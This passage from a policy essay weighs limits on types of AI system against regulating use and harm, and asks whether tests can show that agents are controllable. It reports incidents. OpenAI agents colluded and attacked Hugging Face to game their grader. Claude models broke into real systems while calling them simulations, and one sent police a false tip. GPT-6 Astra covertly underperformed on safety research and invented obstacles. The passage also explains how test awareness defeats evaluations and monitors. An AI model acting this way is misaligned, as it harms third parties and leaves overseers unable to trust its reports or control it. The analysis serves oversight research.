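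That evidence shows that conflict can arise, but not that people must lose. A jailer can hold a cleverer prisoner because the jailer controls the prison. But nobody would build a superintelligence only to lock it up. To be useful it would need contact with the world, which could give it ways to undo its confinement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the general claim that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. This is doubtful as a rule about people, because ministers often direct scientists who are cleverer than they are. But those scientists' advantage is small, they have to obey the same laws, and other scientists can check their work.

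The argument also depends on the system having goals that conflict with people's. Cohen's agent in the sealed room might be far more intelligent than its operator and still gain nothing by escaping. Aguirre's first argument is therefore a strong case against building agents with long-term goals in the outside world, but a weaker one against building highly intelligent systems as such.

The second argument is meant to hold even if the system is perfectly aligned. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences only one week for every fifty that her staff work. However loyal they are, they will have made most decisions long before she hears of them, and the summaries she reads will leave out nearly everything.

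Sienicki and Sienicki partly answer this by arguing that control needn't mean approving every action. The executive could set budgets, forbid certain kinds of deal and appoint auditors who work at the company's speed. Shareholders control companies in roughly this way. But she would have to choose the limits before she knew what would happen that year. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work on agents whose actions can't be reversed. By the time she wanted to stop the company, it might also be running services that nobody could do without.

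The auditors would presumably be AI systems too. Some researchers hope to use a chain of them, with each system overseeing a slightly stronger one. Cohen doubts that this would work with reinforcement learners. He argues that the strongest could take control of the rewards and set every system's to the maximum if its overseers did not intervene. He has no such objection to a chain of systems that imitate people.

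The executive could therefore keep some control. She could change the company's goals, set boundaries and order it to close, and a loyal staff would obey. But she would lose most of her understanding of the company, and with it much of her ability to tell when to use those powers. On the tracing condition, that loss may be enough to make her control no longer meaningful. Aguirre's argument gives more support to the claim that she wouldn't know when to stop the company than to the claim that she couldn't stop it.

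The third argument concerns the people who would build a superintelligence. Companies and countries are racing each other, and anyone who slows down to keep a human in charge risks losing to someone who doesn't. Businesses also save money by delegating more to AI, and agents might spread beyond their makers' reach. These pressures are real, but they come from the builders' circumstances rather than from superintelligence itself. Laws or treaties could reduce them, and if they couldn't, the same pressures would probably defeat a ban too. Aguirre concedes that people might in theory build a controllable superintelligence by expanding formally verified systems gradually and with great care, though he thinks this would mean reversing nearly all of the industry's present priorities.

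That concession makes his conclusion narrower and easier to defend. He gives good reason to doubt that anyone would control a superintelligence built soon, by today's methods, in a race, though he hasn't shown that nobody could ever control one. His argument supports a limit that lasts until developers can explain how people would keep each of the five powers.

### Agents that write their own code

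A third proposal pays less attention to intelligence. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much of the program's course the model decides. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents later broke into. Their five levels could all appear at an online shop that uses AI to answer complaints:

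1. **Simple processor.** The model drafts a reply, and ordinary software decides what happens next. People are in control.
2. **Router.** The model decides whether a complaint goes to refunds or repairs. People have written what happens in each case.
3. **Tool call.** The model chooses a function and fills in the details, such as a £30 refund to a particular customer.
4. **Multi-step agent.** The model keeps choosing actions until it judges the complaint settled. People still decide which functions exist.
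5. **Fully autonomous agent.** The model writes new code and runs it, so it can do things that nobody at the shop provided for.

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, industry surveys and marketing, and considered how each level of autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. They conclude that risks to people grow as people give up control. At the first four levels, a developer decides what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth, the agent may create security breaches that the developer did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 1980 case in which American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error only by checking other warning systems.

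Mitchell and colleagues analyze what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, but say that more autonomous agents may be more helpful and efficient. A shop, for example, benefits if its agent can write a small program to trace a lost parcel.

The fifth level is also unclear. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and executing new code. Every coding agent that runs its own programs is therefore fully autonomous according to the table, even if it works in a closed environment and can delete nothing of value. The same agent meets the definition only if it can get past its constraints, and its developer may not know whether it can. An agent at the fourth level can empty a bank account without writing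 code if one of its functions is to make payments.

Their proposal is easier to apply than Cohen's or Aguirre's, because an engineer can often see from a system's design whether a model chooses its own next step or runs its own code. It is much harder to find out whether the model has a long-term goal or could escape.

### What the public statements would forbid

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's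 national security adviser Susan Rice. In a poll released with the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll suggests wide support, but it is not evidence about whether control is possible.

Some signatories seem to want different things. Russell said the statement only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban "in the usual sense". The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry were right, no scientific consensus could lift the prohibition. The statement leaves open whether people could control superintelligence.

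Even the definition of superintelligence varies. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The statement's introduction, quoted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first definition long before the second.

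*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 repeats the demand about superintelligence and covers much more, from children's chatbots to monopolies. It defines meaningful human control as the "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". Like the four properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, this definition requires ability as well as authority. A separate clause requires an off-switch for powerful systems.

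The declaration also has a "No Reckless Architectures" clause, which says that nobody should design AI systems so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The part about weapons is a rule about use, because a government could connect an ordinary system to its missiles. The other three are closer to limits on types of system, but they cover only abilities that someone designed a system to have. If Cohen is right, an agent's goal and training could lead it to resist shutdown without anyone having designed it to, and its makers could then say that they had obeyed the clause. The declaration partly closes this gap by requiring independent review of highly autonomous systems before they are developed, when it isn't obvious that people could control them.

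| Proposal | What nobody could build | What could end the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Long-term planning agents capable of escaping human control | A way to verify that such agents are safe |
| Aguirre | Full AGI and superintelligence | Enough scientific understanding and ability to govern them, and a deliberate choice by humanity |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run their own code beyond set constraints | None given |
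| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Superintelligence, and the designs it calls reckless | Scientific consensus and public support for superintelligence; none given for the designs |

A system forbidden under one of these limits would often be allowed under another. Suppose a company built a model that outperformed every scientist but only answered questions, with no goal beyond the current conversation. The statement would forbid it, while Cohen's proposal would allow it. A coding agent that spends an hour building a website in a closed environment might fall under Mitchell and colleagues' limit and none of the others. Cohen's proposal could also forbid an agent that had a ten-year goal and was skilled at breaking into computers, long before that agent outperformed people at most other work.

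Each proposal would also stop some projects that would have done no harm. Supporters accept this because they think a single failure could be permanent. Critics would rather act only after someone misuses a system or causes damage, and they doubt anyone can identify the dangerous types in advance.

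## The case for regulating use and harm instead of types

Most new technologies reach the public before anyone has written rules for them. Americans drove cars for more than half a century before the government required seat belts. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the law should mostly treat AI the same way. He argued for this in Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a 2025 podcast debate with Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. As Ball describes it, companies build a technology and people discover what it is good for. When it hurts someone, the courts make those responsible pay. These cases lead to standards, which governments eventually write into law.

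In September 2025, Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence was 80–90% likely within 20 years. He objects that nobody yet knows enough about it to write good rules. He has since joined OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he has a stake in the outcome in his later writing, though he presents it as his own view.

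### Banning something that doesn't exist yet

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that superintelligence has no agreed technical, scientific or legal definition, so a ban would rest on speculation and stop AI models from improving at all. Ball adds that to find out whether such a system is safe, researchers have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a confined setting, which a ban might forbid.

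A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 shows what these critics fear. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that this punishes people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done, and points out that the sponsors say current models can already automate such research. Recklessly violating some of the bill's provisions could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

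But legislators do sometimes ban things that nobody has made, as Britain did when it outlawed the cloning of human babies in 2001. Parliament avoided having to define a clone by making it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. It could do this because scientists already knew from Dolly the sheep how cloning worked. Nobody knows which method would produce superintelligence, so the objection is a good one against a ban defined by the end result. It is weaker against a limit on a known way of building AI, such as training agents to pursue long-term goals.

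### Rules that are hard to undo

Ball worries most that early rules, which are hard to change, may lock in a bad arrangement. His example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Its trials measure a drug's average effect on a large group, on the assumption that a disease is much the same in everyone who has it. Ball says researchers now know that cancer differs from patient to patient, but the system has trouble approving treatments made for one person. He adds that the people who run large trials have an interest in keeping them.

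Legislators could make a similar mistake with AI models that anyone can download. Worried about rogue AI, they might restrict these models and only later discover that the models had been the best check on a few enormously powerful companies. Ball wasn't sure that the models would be such a check, and he took that uncertainty as a reason to wait. But he has been willing to change his mind. He opposed a California safety bill in 2024 and supported its successor in 2025, after newer models impressed him.

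Waiting to regulate can also produce bad rules, because a government may end up improvising them in a crisis. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. They would rather have an expert agency enforce safety testing.

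### An authority strong enough to stop everyone

Enforcing a worldwide ban takes a great deal of power. Ball argues that if the ban let one approved group continue the research, perhaps a cartel of governments, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. If the ban exempted nobody, the authorities would have to be sure of catching every violator. Ball told Wiblin that guaranteeing nobody could build a dangerous open model would require "massive government intrusion into private life". He most fears a tyranny in which a few people control AI, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little power over their lives, and he thinks licensing would make that future more likely.

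Enforcement would be more intrusive the less computing it takes to build the forbidden system. Inspectors could watch a limited number of sites if the system requires a huge data centre, but they would have to watch everyone if a laptop is enough. Ball notes that the computing needed for a given capability falls quickly, which suggests that a limit would become more intrusive the longer it lasted.

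In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, ban superintelligence at home and use its control over advanced chips to keep others from building it. This would still give those countries a lot of power, but none of them would own a superintelligence. Power may also become concentrated without a ban. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies already dominate the frontier, and Ball himself worries about AI companies growing to $50 trillion.

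### Competitors abroad and at home

Raus argues that if the United States alone banned superintelligence, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would keep developing it, and Americans would lack the best tools to defend their networks. Tegmark replies that there are two races. One is for economic and military advantage, and a country can win it with AI tools that people control. The other, which he calls a "suicide race", is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He expects China's leaders to stay out of the second race because they would not tolerate a system that could overthrow them.

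Whether other countries would keep building a banned type of system depends on how bad they think losing control would be. Suppose a country values winning at 100 and pausing at 0, and racing gives it an 80% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing control. If it values losing control at −100, racing is worth 60 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100), so it races even if its rival stops. If it values losing control at −1,000, racing is worth −120, and it does better to stop. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more detailed model with a similar result, in which a country that is behind stops sprinting if it comes to fear catastrophe more, but having fewer chips does not make it stop. A ban in one country could therefore move the work abroad, but perhaps not if the other country also accepted the reasons for the ban.

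The other objection is that limits protect the companies already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that safety rules impose costs that only large firms can bear. An audit costing $20 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, though, and a ban on superintelligence would hit the leading companies first, because they are closest to building it. The objection is more convincing against rules that let those companies continue under supervision.

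### An agent that damages someone else's computers

Suppose a wholesaler asks an AI agent to find out why a supplier's deliveries are late. The agent guesses a password, logs in to the supplier's computers and accidentally deletes the supplier's orders. The supplier loses £400,000.

Ball's first remedy is liability. Companies could release new technology as long as they weren't reckless or grossly negligent, and courts could make them pay for harm. The supplier could sue the wholesaler, the developer or both, and would have a good case against the developer if the agent had guessed passwords in tests and the company had released it anyway. But if both companies had taken reasonable care, the supplier might recover nothing, and the responsibility gap would remain. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, could close the gap as far as compensation is concerned. Raus would also enforce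 existing laws against hacking, but these usually require that a person intended the break-in, and here nobody did.

*Transparency* would help the next potential victim more than this one. If the developer had to report the incident, other companies could check whether their agents also guess passwords. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the scope of this requirement is uncertain. LawAI thinks this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software.

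A third option is *rules for particular uses*. Ball compares AI to the computers in a restaurant, where inspectors check the food but nobody regulates the computer that ordered the ham. By the same logic, the law could require the wholesaler to control which passwords its agents can use, and require hospitals and power companies to secure their networks. Such rules fit existing law well, but lawmakers have to guess which uses are dangerous, and they wouldn't think to include asking about a late delivery.

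The rest is *adaptation*, in which insurers might respond to a few such cases by refusing to cover businesses whose agents can try passwords freely, and developers would train their agents not to do so. By June 2026 Ball wanted a more organised system, in which private auditors licensed by the government would check whether the leading companies followed their own published safety plans. Companies that passed might get some protection from lawsuits, which would encourage them to take part but could also leave the supplier unable to recover its £400,000 from a developer that had passed.

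A limit on types of system might not cover this agent, since it needn't plan far ahead or outperform anyone at most tasks. Supporters of type limits therefore need something like Ball's remedies for ordinary accidents, even if he is wrong about catastrophes.

### Harms too large to pay for

Liability works much less well when the damage exceeds what the company owns. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected cost to society is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion, so it has one hundredth of the incentive to be careful that it should have. Ball accepts that such risks, including a terrorist pandemic, call for more than lawsuits.

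Ball would respond with several imperfect defences. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are, and governments could watch for outbreaks. If three independent defences each stop 95% of attacks, only about one attack in 8,000 gets through all three. But an intelligent attacker looks for weaknesses that the defences share. Ball notes that if companies screen only orders of 50 or more DNA letters, someone can order pieces of 49 and join them up. He accepts that some attackers will succeed, which is reasonable if society can recover from those attacks.

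### A safety standard that needs no forbidden type

Tegmark supports the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but in the debate he defended rules closer to those for medicines. A company would have to show independent experts, with numbers, that its system's benefits outweighed its harms. If the system was very powerful, the company would have to show that people could keep it under control. The law wouldn't need to define superintelligence, because the company would have to prove that its system was safe, whatever it was called.

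His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said that it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Very few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. The true story supports his argument better than his own version did, because it shows that Kelsey could refuse the drug without knowing that it caused birth defects.

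Ball raised two objections. First, an aircraft maker can show that its turbine blades meet a standard, but it is much less clear what the maker of a general-purpose AI would have to show. Second, he expected the regulator's job to grow. He wouldn't worry much if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he wouldn't support such a law. But he thought a panel that included unions and other interest groups might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark proposed starting with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government. A law that narrow would leave the first problem unsolved. It would reduce the second, though legislators could widen the law later.

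The standard would also have to be stricter than those Tegmark borrows from. He says a company must calculate a meltdown risk of less than one in 10,000 years before it can build a nuclear reactor. With 100 such reactors, a country would expect at most about one meltdown a century, which it could survive. If 100 AI systems each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of ending humanity, and the risks were independent, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

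It also matters when approval is required. Medicines need it before sale and reactors before construction. For AI, approval before release could come too late, since the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. If companies needed approval before training, and nobody could show that a certain type of agent was controllable, the standard would in practice be a limit on that type until somebody could.

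### Slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different compromise, in which companies would slow down without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, then agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress in democratic countries, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

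Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they used an extra year or two well.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as influencing when developers build AI above a given level of capability. By that definition, pacing is a kind of type limit, with a capability threshold that changes over time. Elon Musk seemed to mean something weaker. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he endorsed the proposal but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a release would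 not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

Slowing down could reduce the danger of extinction by giving researchers more time, although Miotti replies that it would do nothing about that danger because companies would still build superintelligence in the end. If dangerous systems are two years away and researchers need three years to learn to control them, halving the pace of development gives them four years, which is enough. But if they need ten years, the same slowdown only postpones the problem. It could also delay safety research that depends on better AI.

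The key question is whether anyone can block the next system if the research isn't finished. Amodei wants evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time to make their models safe. If the evaluators could refuse as long as necessary, his plan would resemble Tegmark's standard. If they could only delay or advise, Miotti would be right to worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

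Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the AI race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it decide how fast everyone should go. Amodei asks for government involvement in his proposed slowdown, but President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Without the government, the plan relies largely on companies restraining themselves.

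### Whether the first serious failure could be corrected

Tegmark agrees with Ball that people can usually learn from mistakes, as they did with fire and cars. But hydrogen bombs are too dangerous to sell in shops and regulate only after something goes wrong, and Tegmark thinks superintelligence is more dangerous still. Ball doesn't dispute that some technologies are too dangerous for trial and error, but he put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at well below 1%, perhaps 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies could legally launch a superintelligence without meeting any safety standard.

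A limit that removed the whole risk would be justified if the catastrophe were more than 10,000 times as bad as the harm done by the limit, using Ball's figure for the risk, or about 1.1 times as bad, using Tegmark's. Many people would say that human extinction *is* more than 10,000 times as bad as a delay in new technology. Ball's case therefore also depends on his claim that a limit creates new dangers. On his figure, a limit that raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by 0.01 percentage points would cancel its own benefit, if that tyranny were as bad as extinction.

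Ball also doubted that a company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did.

The attack on Hugging Face fits both views. It was a serious failure that did little lasting damage, and companies responded by inviting in outside evaluators, much as Ball would predict. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could probably recover even from that.

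By November 2026 Ball had accepted that lawmakers should act before some failures happen. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* he supported laws to stop companies from letting AI develop its successors with little or no human oversight, though he opposed banning the use of AI in AI research. He saw almost no evidence that AI was already developing its successors by itself, and he expected audits and reports of smaller incidents to give people warning. That warning depends on the smaller incidents coming first. If the first serious failure involves a system that can already keep people from correcting it, nobody will be able to use what they learn from it.

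## Can tests show that an advanced agent is controllable?

Tests let people find a failure while they can still correct it. If tests could distinguish controllable agents from uncontrollable ones, the law could require agents to pass them and would not need to forbid any type of agent. Cohen and colleagues want to forbid some long-term planning agents largely because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger.

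### The testing dilemma

Cohen and colleagues expect safety tests of very capable agents to be either uninformative or dangerous. To test whether an agent would take control if it got the chance, a developer might put it in a simulated company and leave an administrator's password where the agent will find it. If the agent recognises the simulation and has a goal it can pursue only after release, it does best by leaving the password alone. A good result may therefore mean that the agent is safe, or only that it recognised the test. The developer could make the test more convincing, but a very capable agent might believe it had power only if it really did. If it then misused that power, the test would cause the disaster the developer wanted to rule out.

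How much this matters depends on how often the agent recognises a test. Suppose it would try to seize control whenever it thought the opportunity was real, and that it recognises 95% of tests. Over 100 independent tests, the probability that it recognises every one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so it will almost certainly miss at least one and be caught trying to seize control. If it recognises 99.9% of tests, the probability that it recognises all 100 rises to about 90%. Real tests aren't independent, and if a single clue gave them all away, running more of them wouldn't help.

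If an agent can't tell tests from real use, it has to behave well in real use too, in case it is being tested. Good tests may therefore deter misbehavior that they fail to detect. But this deterrent fails when the agent gets an opportunity to misbehave that no developer could have faked, or one so good that it no longer matters whether anyone is watching.

The agents in the 2026 incidents don't seem to have been the kind Cohen and colleagues would forbid, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about the dilemma. It is better evidence of how well companies test and supervise the agents they already have.

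### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each one, the agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve secret data. The agents were supposed to work alone. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

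ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the secret data, but they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them for how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the data.

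This resembles what Cohen's argument about reward predicts, because the agents targeted the process that graded them instead of the task. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of those already active on the board took part. But they were trying to pass an exercise, and METR didn't find them seeking lasting power. Some agents also risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest, which is odd for an agent that pursues only its own reward, though a few of them probably no longer expected to pass.

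OpenAI's setup was partly to blame for the attack. The company had given the agents impossible exercises and a shared software store through which they could notice one another, and it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Even so, the attack would not have happened if the agents had stopped when they saw that they were exceeding their task.

OpenAI had also had a warning on 4 July, when heavy use by earlier agents crashed the shared store and the company found that agents had gained administrator access to it. It paused some evaluations, wiped the store and restarted on 7 July. By the following evening, new agents were exchanging messages again. On 12 July many of the attackers, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. People regained control of Hugging Face's systems,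 but it isn't clear how much of this was due to their own actions. OpenAI says agents went on to compromise more of its own systems until 19 July.

These agents misbehaved even though they knew they were being evaluated. The test exposed this misbehavior, but only by giving them enough real access to do damage.

METR's account also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. There was far too much material for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, though the same model was behind about 5% of the attackers. METR didn't catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed any lies.

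### Agents that took the real world for a test

The dilemma depends on an agent behaving well when it thinks it is being tested. But in four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, its Claude models caused harm partly because they treated the real world as an exercise.

All four happened during hacking exercises. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

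In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It changed its mind after researchers restarted the models partway through the record and altered the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change Mythos 5's behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now thinks the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless about harm. But the company found no model pursuing a goal beyond its exercise or trying to hide what it had done.

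The other incidents give more reason to think people can direct such agents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's. When researchers replayed the decision, the model took some action against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system saying access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to give up. A fault in its makers' software kept the command for giving up from working, so the model carried on and broke into outside systems.

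In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions, which it considers much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes most of them as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. While producing example tasks for web pages, one model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder, which the police system marked as spam. The model's instructions had ruled out logging in but not submitting forms, and Anthropic doesn't think the model was trying to deceive anyone.

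More recently, an OpenAI model that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot through a gap in its restrictions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. People took far longer to notice some of these incidents than others.

| Incident | Began (2026) | Noticed or stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | Noticed in August | Anthropic |
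| Earliest of the other three Claude incidents | April | Noticed in late July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Locked out on 13 July | METR |
| Claude sends a false tip to the police | 18 July | Noticed on 28 September | Search Engine Journal |
| OpenAI model in training reaches a chatbot | 20 September | Alert after 15 minutes; run stopped about 2.5 hours later | Mint |

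Anthropic discovered its four hacking incidents only by searching old records, when it was too late to intervene. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. The September case suggests that live monitoring can do far better, although an agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they take effect. When the company tested its monitors on the earlier incidents, the live ones caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude, as the model had, that nothing was real.

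### When a good result means little

In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. OpenAI says that its later model GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did.

That may be real progress, but Astra's reasoning also mentioned being tested much more often than Sol's had. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of Astra considerably less useful, Transformer reports (*OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is "the world's most intelligent"*). Mint reports that in simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than Sol to attack software suppliers without permission. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing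 no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed still more signs of knowing when it was being tested, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

In a simulated version of the hacking exercises, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have held back in the real world, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. But Mythos 5 had also said its surroundings were simulated when it was on the real internet.

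Researchers may be able to get around this problem by changing what a model believes instead of trying to fool it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses this approach. Suppose a model starts to write short answers after training documents persuade it that its grader likes them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like short answers too. So the researchers instil opposite beliefs, for example that the grader likes short answers and users like long ones, and see which kind the model writes. The method can work even if the model knows it is being tested, because it relies on what the model thinks will earn a good grade.

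They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. At least for this model, this is evidence against the claim that training with rewards doesn't make systems pursue reward. But siding with a grader is very different from trying to seize control of one, and safety training might have changed the result. A more capable model might also notice that its beliefs conflicted with everything else it knew.

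### Testing the controls instead of the agent

A developer can also test whether people could stop an agent if it tried to cause harm, without judging whether it would. The developer might order the agent to cause as much harm as it can inside a well-guarded environment, then measure how often the monitors catch it and how quickly staff shut it down. The test doesn't depend on fooling the agent, so recognising it gives the agent no special advantage. This comes closer to measuring control, as distinct from alignment.

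But the result is useful only if the agent really tries. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they used Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. A project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once a researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on pairs of coding tasks that were technically the same. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

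When the researchers excluded every case in which Astra openly refused or wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help, the gap shrank only from 6 points to 4.7. It fell to 0.75 points when they also excluded every case in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Someone who searched Astra's reasoning for a decision to do poor work would therefore have missed most of the problem, and OpenAI's monitors did miss it in most of the original sessions.

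OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation for Astra's underperformance on safety research tasks is too much caution. Many of the tasks looked harmful, such as training a model to evade monitoring, and telling Astra to be careful made the performance gap 50% larger. The company found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence whether it would be released. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the AI researcher Neel Nanda's reply that an aligned model would just say it didn't want to help. The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not established the cause.

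The study therefore isn't evidence that Astra was plotting against anyone. People noticed the problem and could switch to another model. But Astra's behavior could distort a test of controls in the same way plotting would. If a developer asked Astra to get past a monitor and it made a poor attempt without saying so, the monitor would look stronger than it was.

### Evidence that testing can work

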